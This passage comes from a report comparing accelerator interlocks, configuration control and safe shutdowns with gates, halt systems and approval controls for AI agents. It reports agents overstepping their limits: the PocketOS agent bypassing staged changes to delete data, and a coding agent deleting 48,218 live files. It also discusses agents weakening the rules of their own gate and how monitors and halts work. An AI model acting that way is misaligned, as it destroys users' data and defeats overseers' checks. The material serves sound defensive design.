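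The Amazon outage included a case of this. AWS uses leases to track the physical servers that run its customers' programs, and the system that renews them depended on DynamoDB. During the outage the leases gradually expired, but programs already running on those servers were unaffected. AWS's software did not start new programs on a server without a lease. For hours, customers had trouble starting new programs, but if the software had treated those servers as empty and erased them, it would have destroyed work in progress.

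### Why a dry run is only a partial search

In a dry run, a tool lists what a command would change without changing anything. Railway has a similar feature called staged changes. Abdelwahab explains that users can collect several modifications, review the differences and discard any they don't want before the rest take effect. The PocketOS agent bypassed staged changes by sending its request straight to an older interface.

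A dry run is worth requiring because it can reveal that a command would remove 40 databases when the agent meant to remove one. But it reports only what the tool itself would change, not later effects such as another department's sales report failing the next Monday. It also describes the system only at the moment it ran, so, as with any check, the system may change before the real command runs.

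It can also describe the right objects in a misleading way. In September 2026, a developer reported that Claude Code, a coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. The agent had been rebuilding a test environment that contained Windows junctions, links that make a folder stored elsewhere look like part of the current one. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that the agent treated the links as ordinary folders and followed them into the live files. The accident also damaged the project's version history beyond recovery.

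A dry run that made the same mistake would probably have listed all those files under the test folder, where deleting them would look harmless, though the number of files might have made a reviewer suspicious. A better check would have resolved each path to the file's actual location and blocked deletion of any file outside the test environment.

### No wall around the data

A search of a tunnel gives good evidence that nobody is inside, because the tunnel has known ends and searchers can check everywhere between the gates. A file system or database has no such boundary. The junctions put live files inside a test folder, and a program on another continent can depend on a table without appearing in any register. A search of the records can find only the dependents that somebody recorded, so finding none is weak evidence that there are none.

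A company can build part of the wall by allowing only listed services to connect to a database. The list of direct users is then complete, and the gate can count them like keys in a key bank. The list still omits anyone who works from a copy, such as a colleague who exported the customer table to a spreadsheet last year and may need a fresh export next month.

Unknown copies cause a different problem when the agent is meant to erase personal data. It may delete the main database, receive confirmation and report that the data is gone while an old export remains on somebody's laptop. A tunnel search does not have this problem because people, unlike data, cannot be copied.

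## Configuration control, bypasses and retesting

The protection system that failed at Oak Ridge in 2013 had worked until technicians tried to improve its power supply. Laboratories use configuration control to prevent such failures, and they apply it to both the safety system and the conditions its designers assumed.

### What Order 420.2E requires

In the United States, the framework is Order 420.2E, which the Department of Energy approved on 5 August 2026 to replace the 2022 version. Small, simple machines are exempt. Any other accelerator at the department's laboratories needs a safety assessment, a safety envelope, a process for unreviewed safety issues and a readiness review.

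The safety assessment describes the facility, estimates the risk of each accelerator hazard with and without controls, and explains how the controls work. The safety envelope sets approved, verifiable operating limits and lists the credited controls, which are the ones the safety analysis relies on. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Linac Commissioning Accelerator Safety Envelope* (2011) is a short example covering the linear accelerator, or linac, that feeds the NSLS-II light source. It sets a maximum beam energy of 250 million electronvolts (MeV) and requires a working PPS, shielding in place and a trained operator on duty.

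The unreviewed safety issue (USI) process is for deciding whether a change or discovery still falls within what the department approved. The readiness review is an independent check, before commissioning or routine operation, that equipment, staff and procedures are ready.

The manager of the department's local office approves the envelope and every change to it. If a credible accident could expose someone at the site boundary to more than 10 millisieverts even with the controls working, a more senior official decides instead.

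### One change, step by step

A change to the NSLS-II linac shows how the process works, although it fell under an earlier version of the order. In 2012, Brookhaven National Laboratory wanted to leave out some of the polyethylene, a plastic that absorbs neutrons, around a slit in the beam line and around one of the blocks that absorb the beam. The polyethylene would be missing on the side facing an earth bank behind a locked fence.

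Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Unreviewed Safety Issue (USI) Process* (2024) has screening questions that apply to removing shielding. Staff first ask whether other approved safety programmes already deal with the hazard completely, which they don't for missing shielding. Staff can also skip the evaluation if they are replacing a part like for like, but removing shielding doesn't qualify. They then ask whether the change would make a control less effective. Removing shielding would, so it needs a formal evaluation.

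Brookhaven's evaluation assumed that a 230 MeV beam would be lost entirely in the block. The dose rate outside the fence would rise by about 30%, to 0.37 microsieverts per hour. A person who spent 125 hours a year there would receive 46 microsieverts, below the laboratory's own limit of 250. The evaluation became an addendum to the safety assessment.

Under Order 420.2E, a laboratory can approve such a change itself if the existing envelope adequately covers the hazard. Otherwise, the department must approve it before the work starts. The department must also approve anything staff expect to exceed a limit in the envelope, such as running this linac at 300 MeV.

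Staff sometimes discover a hazard that wasn't part of any proposed change, such as an unexpected hole in the shielding, which is Berkeley's example. If the envelope doesn't adequately cover the hazard, or after any violation of the envelope, they must suspend the affected work immediately and put the machine in a safe and stable state.

If the department has ordered a shutdown because of a violation, the manager of its local office must approve the restart. Berkeley also needs that office's written approval to resume work after discovering a hazard that the envelope doesn't cover. The 2011 envelope for the NSLS-II linac was more lenient, because the managers responsible for the linac could authorise a restart after a violation if they told the department first.

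### A change that nobody proposed

None of this review stopped the mishap of May 2012, in which operators steered the same linac's beam past its shield. A magnet's effect on an electron beam follows a simple rule:

bending angle ∝ magnet current / beam energy

The operators were tuning at 100 MeV, half the planned energy, so a given magnet current bent the beam twice as far. The mistaken current setting doubled the bend again, which made the error fourfold.

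According to Rokni, the failure analysis assumed that the beam would still have at least 170 MeV after losing one klystron. The envelope had a maximum energy but no minimum, so the tuning stayed within its energy limit. A lower-energy beam needs thinner shielding, but it can reach places that a higher-energy beam can't, so the shielding has to cover those places too.

The machine had already run at low energy. *Results of NSLS-II Linac Commissioning*, by Fliller, Blednykh and colleagues, reports that staff had started in March at 50 MeV with a single low-charge bunch. In May the operators combined low energy with a much larger charge, and apparently nobody treated the combination as a change that needed review.

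The investigators blamed poor change management, including a failure to track changes to shielding assumptions. They also found that the readiness review had not checked that staff were following the procedures. Staff had not done the required radiation survey at 100 MeV because the procedure defined it poorly. The logs showed raised radiation on four days between 11 and 25 May, but the control system had been misinterpreting data from the monitors. Brookhaven ended commissioning on 18 June, after finding that the shield at the magnet was too small to catch every beam the magnet could misdirect.

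When staff revised the shielding list to remove the polyethylene, they did not change the entry for lead shields just beyond this magnet, which were meant to protect a wall from a misdirected beam. A sound review of one proposed change can still leave a bad assumption nearby uncorrected.

### Locked racks and controlled drawings

Cossairt (2017), in *Radiation Safety Interlock Systems*, sets out Fermilab's rules for configuration control. Every interlock system needs a complete set of drawings, a written description of its functions and a written test procedure before anyone uses it. A senior radiation safety officer approves major changes, such as most changes to a device that shuts off the beam. The officer assigned to the area can approve minor ones, which include changing the level at which a radiation detector trips.

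Someone has to decide which changes are minor, and staff at Oak Ridge got this wrong. Even changing a trip level requires care, because a detector set a thousand times too high gives little more protection than a disconnected one.

Locks on the equipment racks prevent casual changes only if people close them. On the evening of 12 May 2025, a coordinator at NSLS-II found an open padlock on a PPS cabinet. Staff found another the next morning. Fliller (2025), in *Lesson Learned*, describes this as a violation of the safety envelope. Checklists from 8 and 9 May had shown every cabinet locked, but people had since opened cabinets to reset faults. No rule required them to verify the lock afterwards, and nobody had recorded who opened which cabinet. Staff gave conflicting accounts of one cabinet, and the laboratory never found out what had happened at the other.

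Brookhaven's remedies included a signed log at each cabinet and locks that hold the key until someone closes them. It also decided to move some reset buttons outside the cabinets, which is probably the best of the three remedies because it gives people less reason to open the cabinets.

### Bypasses

A bypass makes an interlock ignore one of its inputs. For example, a technician might put a wire across a broken door switch so that the beam can run until a new switch arrives. The obvious danger is that people forget to remove the wire.

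Jefferson Lab's *Interlock Bypass Program* guards against this on ordinary equipment, while the laboratory's personnel safety system has a separate policy. Only trained people may install a bypass, and they must identify it with a tag, an entry in an electronic log, or both. Each log entry has a removal date, and the log emails the person responsible for the affected system. Whoever installed the bypass must remove or extend the entry by that date.

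Bypasses of radiation safety systems need more protection. At the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray source at Argonne National Laboratory, the *APS Policy on Control of Radiation Safety System Bypasses* (2023) allows a bypass during operation only if other controls compensate for it or staff have locked out the hazard. One person installs the bypass and another independently checks it. The bypass may last for one run of the machine, up to 120 days, after which a senior manager has to approve it again. If it affects a credited control, it may also have to go through the USI process.

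The same policy covers "forces", software commands that override what a controller reads from its sensors. Forces are easier to overlook than a wire, so the software must display them conspicuously. Since a 2023 upgrade, the accelerator's access interlocks have not allowed forces.

Fermilab requires staff to check, after placing a jumper, that it bypasses only the intended component. After removing the jumper, they must check that the component works again. They also inventory all jumpers once a year.

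### Full tests and their intervals

Fermilab tests each interlock system in full every six months while it is in use, including every key, door switch and shut-off device. A 2017 revision of the rules allowed a grace period of up to four months. Stretching the interval from six months to ten raises the average probability of failure on demand by two thirds, according to the λT/2 formula. Any repair also requires a test before people rely on the system again.

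Fermilab tests its searchers too. Safety officers can hide dummies in an enclosure to see whether the people who search it find them.

Brookhaven National Laboratory used the USI process to change an interlock test interval. Its *EMS, FUA and SAD/ASE Checklist for Photon Sources Directorate Reviews* (2011) records that the NSLS-II linac's safety assessment required tests every six months, or eight with permission. Staff replaced this requirement with a reference to the laboratory's general radiation manual, which allowed twelve months between tests. They cited a study that found a very low failure rate at either interval, and noted that the assessment would stay current if the manual changed.

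That convenience has a cost. Anyone who revises the manual now also changes the linac's safety requirements, perhaps without thinking about the linac.

### Thirteen minutes at J-PARC

An alarm may be the first sign that a machine has changed, so anyone who resets it without finding the cause is choosing to run the machine in an unknown condition. This seems to have happened at J-PARC, a proton accelerator complex in Tokai, Japan, on 23 May 2013.

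J-PARC normally sent about 30 trillion protons to a gold target over two seconds. Koseki and Naito explain in *Radioactive Material Leak at the Hadron Experimental Facility of J-PARC* (2014) that a faulty magnet power supply caused 20 trillion to arrive in five milliseconds instead. The target reached an estimated 2,057°C, about a thousand degrees above gold's melting point. Radioactive material escaped from the target's container, which was not airtight, and reached the hall where people were working.

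KEK, one of the two organisations that run J-PARC, describes the release in its official notice, *Accident at J-PARC Hadron Experimental Facility* (2013), but doesn't mention anyone resetting an alarm. That detail comes from the press. According to The Japan Times' *J-PARC leak signals poor sense of crisis* (2013), an alarm sounded at 11:55 and the experiment stopped. The researcher in charge decided there was no danger and restarted the equipment 13 minutes later. Physics Today's *Japanese physics lab ignores radiation leak* (2013), citing the newspaper Asahi Shimbun, adds that the experiment stopped several times that day as radiation levels rose, and that staff kept resuming it. At 3:15 p.m. somebody turned on a ventilator. KEK confirms that exhaust fans carried radioactive particles out of the building.

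Of the 102 people who entered the controlled area after the accident, 34 had detectable doses, between 0.1 and 1.7 millisieverts. The doses were small, but *Present Status of J-PARC* (Koseki and Hasegawa) reports that the accident led to a seven-month shutdown.

Before the accident, an abnormal current in the power supply triggered only a warning. J-PARC decided that such a current should stop the beam automatically, in less than one millisecond instead of more than six. The speed matters as much as the automatic stop, because a six-millisecond shutdown would have come too late for a five-millisecond burst.

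However, an interlock on the power supply would not have settled whether the researcher should restart. The researcher reportedly did so after seeing no danger. Under Berkeley's procedure, by contrast, work stops if a discovered condition could credibly create a hazard outside the envelope, and it does not resume until staff have evaluated the condition.

After a fire in another J-PARC building in January 2015, a safety committee called for better control of equipment changes across the whole centre (Ibaraki Prefecture, 2015).

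### What counts as a change to an agent

An AI agent has more parts that can change than its model. The table lists those that a company should put under configuration control.

| Part | Example of a change | Possible effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The supplier releases an update | The agent proposes different calls, or reacts differently to a refusal |
| Prompt | Someone adds "finish without asking questions" | The agent consults people less often |
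| Tool | The agent gets a web browser | It can reach a service without passing the gate |
| Credential scope | A token for one project becomes a token for the whole account | A mistaken call can do more damage |
| Gate rule | A developer exempts "temporary" storage | The gate admits calls that it used to refuse |
| Data source | The gate starts using a different register of live systems | The gate may apply a sound rule to wrong facts |

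Some edits don't need a full evaluation. Correcting a typo in the prompt, for example, is close to a like-for-like replacement. But somebody should decide whether each edit needs a full evaluation and record the decision, because a one-line edit can matter more than a new model.

### Screening a model upgrade

Suppose a company uses an agent to clear out unused cloud storage. A gate lets the agent delete test volumes but sends a person any request to delete a live volume. The company wants to switch to a new version of the model. Berkeley's questions adapt fairly easily to this case.

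| Screening question | Answer for the upgrade |
|---|---|
| Do other safeguards already deal with the hazard completely? | No. A wrong deletion could still destroy live data. |
| Is this a like-for-like replacement? | No. The new model accepts the same inputs and tools, but nobody can show that it will behave the same way. |
| Could the change make a control less effective? | Yes. The fixed rules are unaffected, but the person who approves deletions may face more requests, or more persuasive ones. |
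| Could it create a hazard or change an existing one? | Yes. The new model is better at operating a browser, so it may be able to use the storage provider's website. |

Either of the last two answers requires an evaluation. The company could run the old and new models on 2,000 practice tasks with dummy storage. Suppose the old model makes 4 requests that the gate has to refuse, the new one makes 18, and the company's envelope allows 10. The upgrade then exceeds the envelope, and someone outside the team that wants it should decide whether it goes ahead. The team might lower the number by removing a tool the agent rarely needs, but it would then have to repeat the test.

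If the company notices the increase only after switching, the increase is a discovered condition. The company should suspend the agent's ability to delete before investigating. If the supplier still offers the old version, returning to it may be the quickest way to restore an approved configuration.

The NSLS-II linac is also an example of why the envelope should not be based on the assumption that less powerful means safer. Some software switches to a smaller model when the main one is busy or too expensive. The smaller model may seem less dangerous, but it could misread an instruction that the larger one follows. If the company tested only the larger model, the switch takes the agent outside the tested range, just as running at 100 MeV did for the linac.

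### Skipping permission prompts

Many coding agents have a mode that skips permission prompts so that they can work for hours without interruption. One good reason to use it is that someone who sees a hundred prompts an hour soon stops reading them. The mode is still a bypass, so it needs an owner, an expiry time and a compensating control.

A developer who wants an agent to rebuild a test database overnight could log a bypass of the approval prompts under their own name and set it to expire at eight the next morning. As a compensating control, the agent might use an account that can reach only the test database. Before leaving, the developer should try a forbidden request on a dummy version of the live database to check that the bypass has removed only the prompts. In the morning, they should check that the prompts are back.

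The expiry of a bypass is easier to enforce in software because the gate can end the bypass automatically, whereas a wire that bypasses a hardware interlock stays in the rack until someone removes it. This works only if the gate controls the bypass setting. If a developer has put the setting in a start-up script, the agent will skip the approval prompts every time it starts, even after everyone has forgotten why the bypass was added.

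It also helps to make the bypass narrow. The developer may only need the agent to run tests and edit files in one folder without prompts. Turning off every prompt also removes the checks on all its other actions, like putting a wire across every switch in the rack.

### Why the agent can't write the rules

An agent that can edit its gate's rules might weaken them to finish a task. Another reason to prevent such edits is that a test result applies only to the version of the rules tested. If the agent can make unreviewed changes during any task, earlier test results may not apply to the current rules.

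The gate can detect unapproved changes to its rules by checking a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the text of the approved rules. If the current rules produce a different code, the gate refuses every call. The approved fingerprint has to be stored where the agent can't change it. The agent can still suggest a new rule, but a person has to review it and run the tests before the gate loads it.

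The same goes for any company register that the rules refer to. Anyone who edits it changes what the gate allows, much as a revision of Brookhaven's radiation manual could change the linac's test interval.

### Certifying the gate once

Yearly certification suits a PPS because its design rarely changes. If a supplier updates a model every month and each certificate covers one version, a company that certifies once a year is covered for only one month out of twelve. Certifying every month, with 3,000 varied test calls for each version, would take 36,000 calls a year. Reusing old calls takes less work, but they may be in the new model's training data. Refusing updates works only until the supplier withdraws the old version. At a minimum, the company should request a fixed version by its full name, because a general name may later point to a different model.

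One option is to certify only the gate, not the model. Accelerator laboratories do something similar. SLAC's physicists can change their control programs without recertifying the personnel protection system (PPS), because the PPS doesn't depend on those programs.

This is a good answer for a gate that would make the right decision whatever the model sent. If the gate refuses every request to delete live storage, and the agent has no other route to that storage, a new model makes no difference. But the answer is poor if the certificate depends on how the model behaves. The beam at Brookhaven changed between March and May 2012, and the shield, though it hadn't deteriorated, was in the wrong place for the new beam. Similarly, a person who can carefully review 20 requests a day can't carefully review 400 from a new model. A checker built on a language model may also share more blind spots with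 the new version than with the old one.

A reasonable compromise is to test the gate in full every year and after every change to it, and to keep a list of everything the certificate assumes about the model. After each model update, the company rechecks only that list. A gate with fixed rules and no alternative routes has a short list, so monthly model updates are manageable. If the gate relies on a model's judgement, the list may be so long that the company has to repeat most of the certification.

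Even a short list is harder to check for a model than for a beam. Engineers could have calculated where a 100 MeV beam would go if anyone had asked, because the beam's energy and the magnet current determine its path. No similar calculation predicts what a new model will do when a credential fails. The company has to find out by testing, and it can test only the situations that somebody has thought of.

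## What counts as a safe stop

At SLAC, tripping the interlock is almost always right. The contactors cut power to the klystrons, the prompt radiation ends, and it stays off without further action. Some machines can't be made safe by switching them off, and the same is true of many tasks that people give to AI agents.

### A beam that keeps circulating

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN circulates two beams of protons in opposite directions around a 27-kilometre ring for hours at a time. Switching off the source has no effect on the protons already in the ring. Switching off the magnets would be worse, because they keep the beams away from the walls.

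The design values come from Todd (2006), in *A Beam Interlock System for CERN High Energy Accelerators*. Each beam has 2,808 bunches of 115 billion protons, and each proton reaches 7 trillion electronvolts. The stored energy is therefore

E = 3.23 × 10¹⁴ protons × 7 × 10¹² eV ≈ 362 megajoules

which agrees with the 360 megajoules in Nouvel (2013), in *Design of a dependable Interlock System for linear colliders*. It takes about 0.8 megajoules to melt a kilogram of copper, so one beam could melt some 450 kilograms. Todd estimates that at full energy, losing less than a fifth of a single bunch into the machine could damage it.

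The magnets store even more energy, about 10 gigajoules in total. Schmidt describes a 2008 accident in which some of it escaped during tests with no beam in the ring. A faulty connection between magnets opened, and the resulting electrical arc set off a pressure wave in the helium coolant. The wave damaged about 600 metres of the machine, and CERN had to repair 53 magnets. The magnets therefore need a controlled shutdown too, for example by switching a resistor into the circuit to absorb the energy.

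### From a fault to the dump block

The only part of the LHC that can take the full beam without damage is a graphite block called the beam dump. Fast "kicker" magnets deflect the beam out of the ring towards it. Protons that passed while the kickers were still building to full strength would be only partly deflected and could hit the machine. CERN therefore leaves a 3-microsecond gap in the beam, called the abort gap, and the dump system fires the kickers only when this gap reaches them.

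About 180 systems around the ring can request a dump. They report to sixteen controllers for each beam, connected by optical fibre in a permit loop. A generator sends a fixed-frequency signal around the loop, and each controller passes it on only while all its inputs give permission. If the signal disappears, a detector at the dump system triggers the dump. A component stuck on or off usually can't produce the right frequency, so its failure also removes the permit. The generator keeps running only while its own signal returns to it, so a broken loop stays off until someone re-arms it.

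One turn of the ring takes about 90 microseconds. In Todd's design, the fastest detectors respond in about 40 microseconds and the interlock has 100 to pass on the request. The dump system may then wait one turn for the abort gap, and the beam takes another turn to leave:

40 + 100 + 90 + 90 = 320 microseconds

Some failures are too fast even for this. For instance, if a kicker misfires, the whole beam can be lost within 100 microseconds. CERN protects against these failures with absorbers, which are blocks of carbon or metal close to the beam's path. Absorbers need no signal to work.

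When the interlock requests a dump, it also blocks new beam from entering the ring and signals the equipment to save the data recorded just before the dump, so that engineers can find the cause.

### Making an active stop dependable

If a SLAC relay loses power, the beam stops. At the LHC, kicker magnets have to fire at the right moment to remove the beam, so a failure of the stopping system is itself dangerous. Todd notes that the Tevatron, Fermilab's former collider, had already had a failure in which the beam could not be removed.

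CERN handles this with redundancy along most of the chain. Each beam has two permit loops, running in opposite directions, so a dump request reaches the dump system by the shorter route. Most faults also show up in more than one detector. If a magnet fails and its own protection misses the failure, the beam-loss monitors should still detect the straying protons. One of these monitors is connected directly to the dump system, so it doesn't depend on the permit loops.

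The target for the whole chain was safety integrity level 3, or at most 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. Todd assumed 400 ten-hour runs a year for twenty years, or 80,000 hours in total. Meeting the target would therefore keep the chance of a dangerous failure over the machine's life to at most 0.8%.

Operators at the LHC also can't start something that the machine isn't ready to stop. The dump system is an input to the interlock, so the LHC cannot keep its permit unless the dump is ready. Similarly, the superconducting magnets can run only while their backup power supplies are working.

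### Four kinds of agent action

The same distinction between passive and active stops applies to what an agent does.

| Action | If the agent stops halfway | Safe stop |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a file | Nothing has changed | Stop at once |
| Migrating a database | Some records may be in the old format and some in the new | Finish, or roll back |
| Sending a payment | The money may already have gone | Compensate, for example with a refund |
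| Heating a chemical reactor | The reaction may continue without control | Run a controlled shutdown |

A database migration changes how a database is organised, for example by splitting one address field into several. Many databases can do this inside a transaction, which keeps the changes provisional until a final "commit". If the agent disappears before then, the database automatically returns to its earlier state, which makes a transaction almost as good as a relay for stopping safely.

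Large migrations often commit in batches, however, so stopping during batch 40 of 100 leaves the data in two formats. The end of a batch can serve as the abort gap. The stop is delayed until then, up to a known limit, and a prepared script then completes or reverses the migration. The gate should block the first batch until somebody has tested that script.

Nobody can roll back a payment that has reached another bank. A refund is a new action meant to offset the old one, called a compensation, and it may fail or arrive too late to help. In programming, a saga is a series of steps that each have a compensation prepared. Khan points out that many payments have two phases, an authorisation that reserves the money and a capture that takes it. If a person rejects the capture, the reservation remains until something cancels it. It makes sense to require approval at the capture, because it is harder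 to reverse, and to prepare the cancellation in advance.

A chemical reactor may need its cooling pumps to run for an hour after the heater goes off. The agent should be able to request a shutdown, but a local controller should carry it out so that the shutdown works even if the agent has crashed. Todd argues that a safety system must react predictably, which rules out neural networks and other learning systems. The need for predictability is also a good reason not to let an agent improvise its own clean-up.

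### Four guarantees and a leak

Agent frameworks, the software that developers use to build agents, usually offer some way to pause, cancel or time out a run. Khan's July 2026 study sets out four guarantees that an operator might reasonably expect from these controls:

1. While a run is waiting for approval, none of the actions that the pause is supposed to hold takes effect.
2. An action that the person rejects never takes effect.
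3. When a run resumes, each action takes effect at most once.
4. After the framework reports that a run has been cancelled or has timed out, none of its actions takes effect.

An action "takes effect" when the tool can no longer take it back, for example when a payment request captures the money.

Khan tested LangGraph, its JavaScript version, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. CrewAI asks for human feedback only after a tool has run, so it has no approval gate to test. The other five failed the first two guarantees in the same way. If an agent started two actions in parallel and one had to wait for approval, the framework paused that branch but let the other action finish, even if the plan was later rejected.

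These first tests used small scripted workflows with no AI model, so they show how the frameworks behave rather than which actions a model is likely to request. Khan also ran 1,000 random workflows through LangGraph. All 577 actions scheduled in the same step as the approval ran during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps ran during the pause, nor did any of the 363 actions that came after the approval on its own branch. A developer can avoid the leak by putting an approval directly before every dangerous action, but has to remember to do so.

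With live models, the leak occurred in 215 of 1,200 runs on LangGraph.

| Model | Runs in which an action took effect during the pause |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek | 0 of 300 |

Whenever a model issued the risky combination of calls, the action went through. DeepSeek's score is zero because it never issued them together.

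Khan chose three tasks likely to cause the problem, so the overall rate of 18% is not an estimate for everyday use. On customer-service tasks from an independent benchmark, GPT-4o and Claude never combined a consequential action with a harmless lookup in the same batch. But of the 52 GPT-4o batches that contained a consequential action, 9 contained more than one. When Khan gave GPT-4o tasks that called for two consequential actions, such as deploying software and notifying people, it issued both at once in all 500 runs. The leak seems to depend more on the task than on how cautious the model is.

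Frameworks don't formally offer all four guarantees, and Khan doesn't call every gap a bug. But LangGraph's documentation refers to pausing "graph execution", which most people would take to mean the whole run.

### Replayed, orphaned and late effects

The other failures broke the third and fourth guarantees.

After an approval, both versions of LangGraph restart the interrupted step from its beginning, so the agent repeats any action it already took in that step, such as sending an email. The LlamaIndex, Microsoft and OpenAI frameworks avoid this by saving completed work.

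An orphaned effect occurs after the framework reports that it has cancelled the run, because a tool is still working in a separate thread (a part of the program that runs alongside the rest). Khan found orphaned effects in all six frameworks, although in the JavaScript version of LangGraph they didn't need a separate thread.

A late effect is one that occurs after a timeout. Late effects occurred in both versions of LangGraph and in Microsoft's framework. CrewAI kept the caller waiting past the deadline while the action went ahead. OpenAI's framework sensibly doesn't allow a timeout on a tool it can't interrupt, since the timeout would falsely imply that the tool could be stopped.

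Orphaned and late effects are particularly awkward because the operator has received a message that the run is over. The operator might start a replacement run, and then both runs could pay the same invoice.

Khan found thirteen public bug reports of related failures. Several describe repeated work or runs that continued after cancellation, but none describes an action that took effect while a person was deciding. The leak may be rare in practice, or people may blame something else when it happens.

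### An external gate that keeps count

A tool has to ask Khan's external gate, SoundGate, before it acts. Each request carries the identity of the run and a key for the action, such as "refund for order 1042", which must stay the same if the agent tries again. The gate then makes these checks in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If the gate has already released this action, refuse it as a duplicate.
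3. If a person has rejected it, refuse.
4. If it needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

An orphaned tool can keep computing after a cancellation, but its request fails at the first check. A replayed action fails at the second check. The gate holds individual actions rather than the whole agent, so harmless work can continue while an action awaits approval.

If the software creates a new key for every attempt, the gate can't detect a repeat. If two different refunds share a key, the gate refuses the second one, which is inconvenient but safe.

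Khan used formal verification, meaning mathematical proof and exhaustive checking, on a model of the gate's core logic. One tool checked the safety rules in all 74.8 million states the model could reach with four runs and three actions. Another proved that the same rules hold for any number of runs. To connect the model to the real program, Khan ran 12 million random operations through both and found no difference, which Khan describes as testing, not proof. Random testing and model checking each found a bug that ordinary tests had missed. One of the bugs could have released the same action twice.

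With the gate in place, none of the 1,200 live runs leaked. In a separate trial of 20 customer-service episodes, each about 38 seconds long, the gate released all 20 legitimate writes and delayed each write by a median of 1.1 milliseconds. Saving every decision to disk, so that the gate's records survive a crash, raises the delay to roughly 7 to 11 milliseconds. That is still short compared with the time a person needs to approve a payment.

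The gate controls only the effects that pass through it. If the operating system blocks every network connection that bypasses the gate, a tool that a developer forgot to connect to it produces an error instead of an unapproved payment. In practice, something outside the blocked process has to carry out the actions that the gate releases. Shared files and memory need separate restrictions.

The gate also can't take back an action it has released. If a person approves a payment and then presses stop while the bank is processing it, the payment may still go through.

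### OpenAI's 35-second halt

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes a central system that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI's *Control Room*, from earlier that month, explains that the system covers training, evaluation and data processing, and works with the monitors that look for misbehaving models.

According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), a monitor sends Control Room the identity of a job that should stop. The next time the job requests model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request if it doesn't. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, which stores recent permissions so that the software doesn't have to look them up each time. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate. If Control Room fails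 or somebody tampers with it, the software rejects all the requests it covers.

This is energise-to-run on a large scale, and the cache is like a relay that takes 35 seconds to drop out. That is quick enough to stop a training run that would otherwise continue for days, but far too slow to stop a destructive call. At 200 milliseconds per payment capture, which Khan uses as a typical time, an agent could make 175 consecutive payments in 35 seconds. The coding agent that deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds would have removed about 16,000 of them in that time, and the PocketOS deletion needed only one request.

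The 35 seconds also start only when someone or something decides to stop the job, so the time needed to notice the problem is additional. A script the agent has already started, such as one that deletes old files in a loop, can keep running without further model output.

A halt system is still worth having because it limits how long a misbehaving agent can go on making new plans, which a gate that checks individual actions doesn't do. But a company that has only a halt system should treat its high-consequence actions as unprotected.

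### Stopping the agent, its effects and the damage

It helps to treat a stop as three separate jobs.

| Job | At the LHC | For an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the source | Block new beam from entering the ring | Refuse further model output |
| Stop the effects | Send the circulating beam to the dump | Refuse late calls and cancel queued or scheduled work |
| Restore the world | Repair whatever the beam has damaged | Restore backups, send refunds, correct records |

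Suppose an agent is paying 500 invoices, and an operator notices after 200 that the agent has been using an outdated list of bank accounts. The operator should first cancel the run at the gate, because that takes milliseconds and blocks invoice 201, and then halt the model.

Invoice 200 is harder because the gate released it but the bank hasn't answered, so nobody knows whether the money has moved. Sending it again could pay twice, and refunding it could return money that never left. Before doing either, someone has to use the payment's key to ask the bank what happened. Then the company has to find out which of the other 199 payments went to the wrong account and ask for the money back. This could take weeks, even though the agent stopped almost instantly.

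If the gate blocks everything from a cancelled run, it will also block that run's rollback. The rollback therefore needs a separate identity, a narrow credential and steps that people have prepared and tested beforehand. It should still go through the gate, because a faulty rollback script can do as much damage as a faulty agent.

The operator's screen should show the status of each of the three jobs separately. A single "stopped" message could appear when the model has stopped producing output but a scheduled payment is still due at midnight.

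### No dump block for an agent

CERN's rule that the beam dump must be ready before there is any beam carries over well to AI agents. A gate can block a migration from starting without a tested rollback, or a batch of payments without a limit on the total. Like the LHC's absorbers, the limit reduces the damage even when nobody reacts in time.

But the LHC has one response that suits nearly every fault. Its failures lead sooner or later to lost beam, and the same graphite block can absorb the beam whatever the cause. An agent may have a half-finished migration, two captured payments and a hot reactor at the same time. Each needs a different safe stop, and one can interfere with another. For example, restoring last night's database would erase the record of this morning's payments without returning the money.

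## AI agents behind interlocks at accelerators and laboratories

Several laboratories let AI agents operate equipment that has its own interlocks. Staff at two American X-ray sources have connected agents to the accelerator or its instruments. Physicists at Duke University let an agent write control programs for trapped ions, and engineers at Imperial College London have tested agents on a simulated chemical plant.

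### An experiment at the Advanced Light Source

The Advanced Light Source (ALS), at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, keeps electrons circulating in a ring. The electrons emit X-rays that feed more than 40 beamlines, the stations where scientists do their experiments. If the ring loses its beam, all the experiments stop for at least half an hour and sometimes several hours. The control system has more than 230,000 process variables, named channels that each carry a reading or a setting.

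For an unusual measurement, a physicist normally has to find the right channels and write a script. *Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025) describes a framework that lets an agent do this. The language model has to write a complete plan, with the inputs and outputs of each step, before it calls any tool. An operator can edit or reject the plan, which is harder with an agent that chooses each step only after seeing the last result. Scripts that analyse data run in a read-only mode, while those that change the machine need a write-enabled mode, which at the ALS requires an operator's approval.

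In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments*, Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues (2026) used Osprey to study the ring's insertion devices, which are rows of magnets that make the electrons wiggle and give off X-rays. Changing the gap between the rows changes the X-rays but can also disturb the electron beam. The researchers wanted to know whether the beam's height depended only on the gap or also on whether the gap had been opening or closing, an effect called hysteresis.

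The agent received a four-sentence request to find the range of each gap over the previous three days, move each device from its widest gap to its narrowest and back, and measure the beam at 30 points along the way. It turned "last three days" into dates and looked up the channels in a database of about 10,000 important ones. It then wrote separate scripts to extract the ranges from the archive, move the devices and plot the results. Each device took at least six minutes, with a five-second wait and one second of readings at each point.

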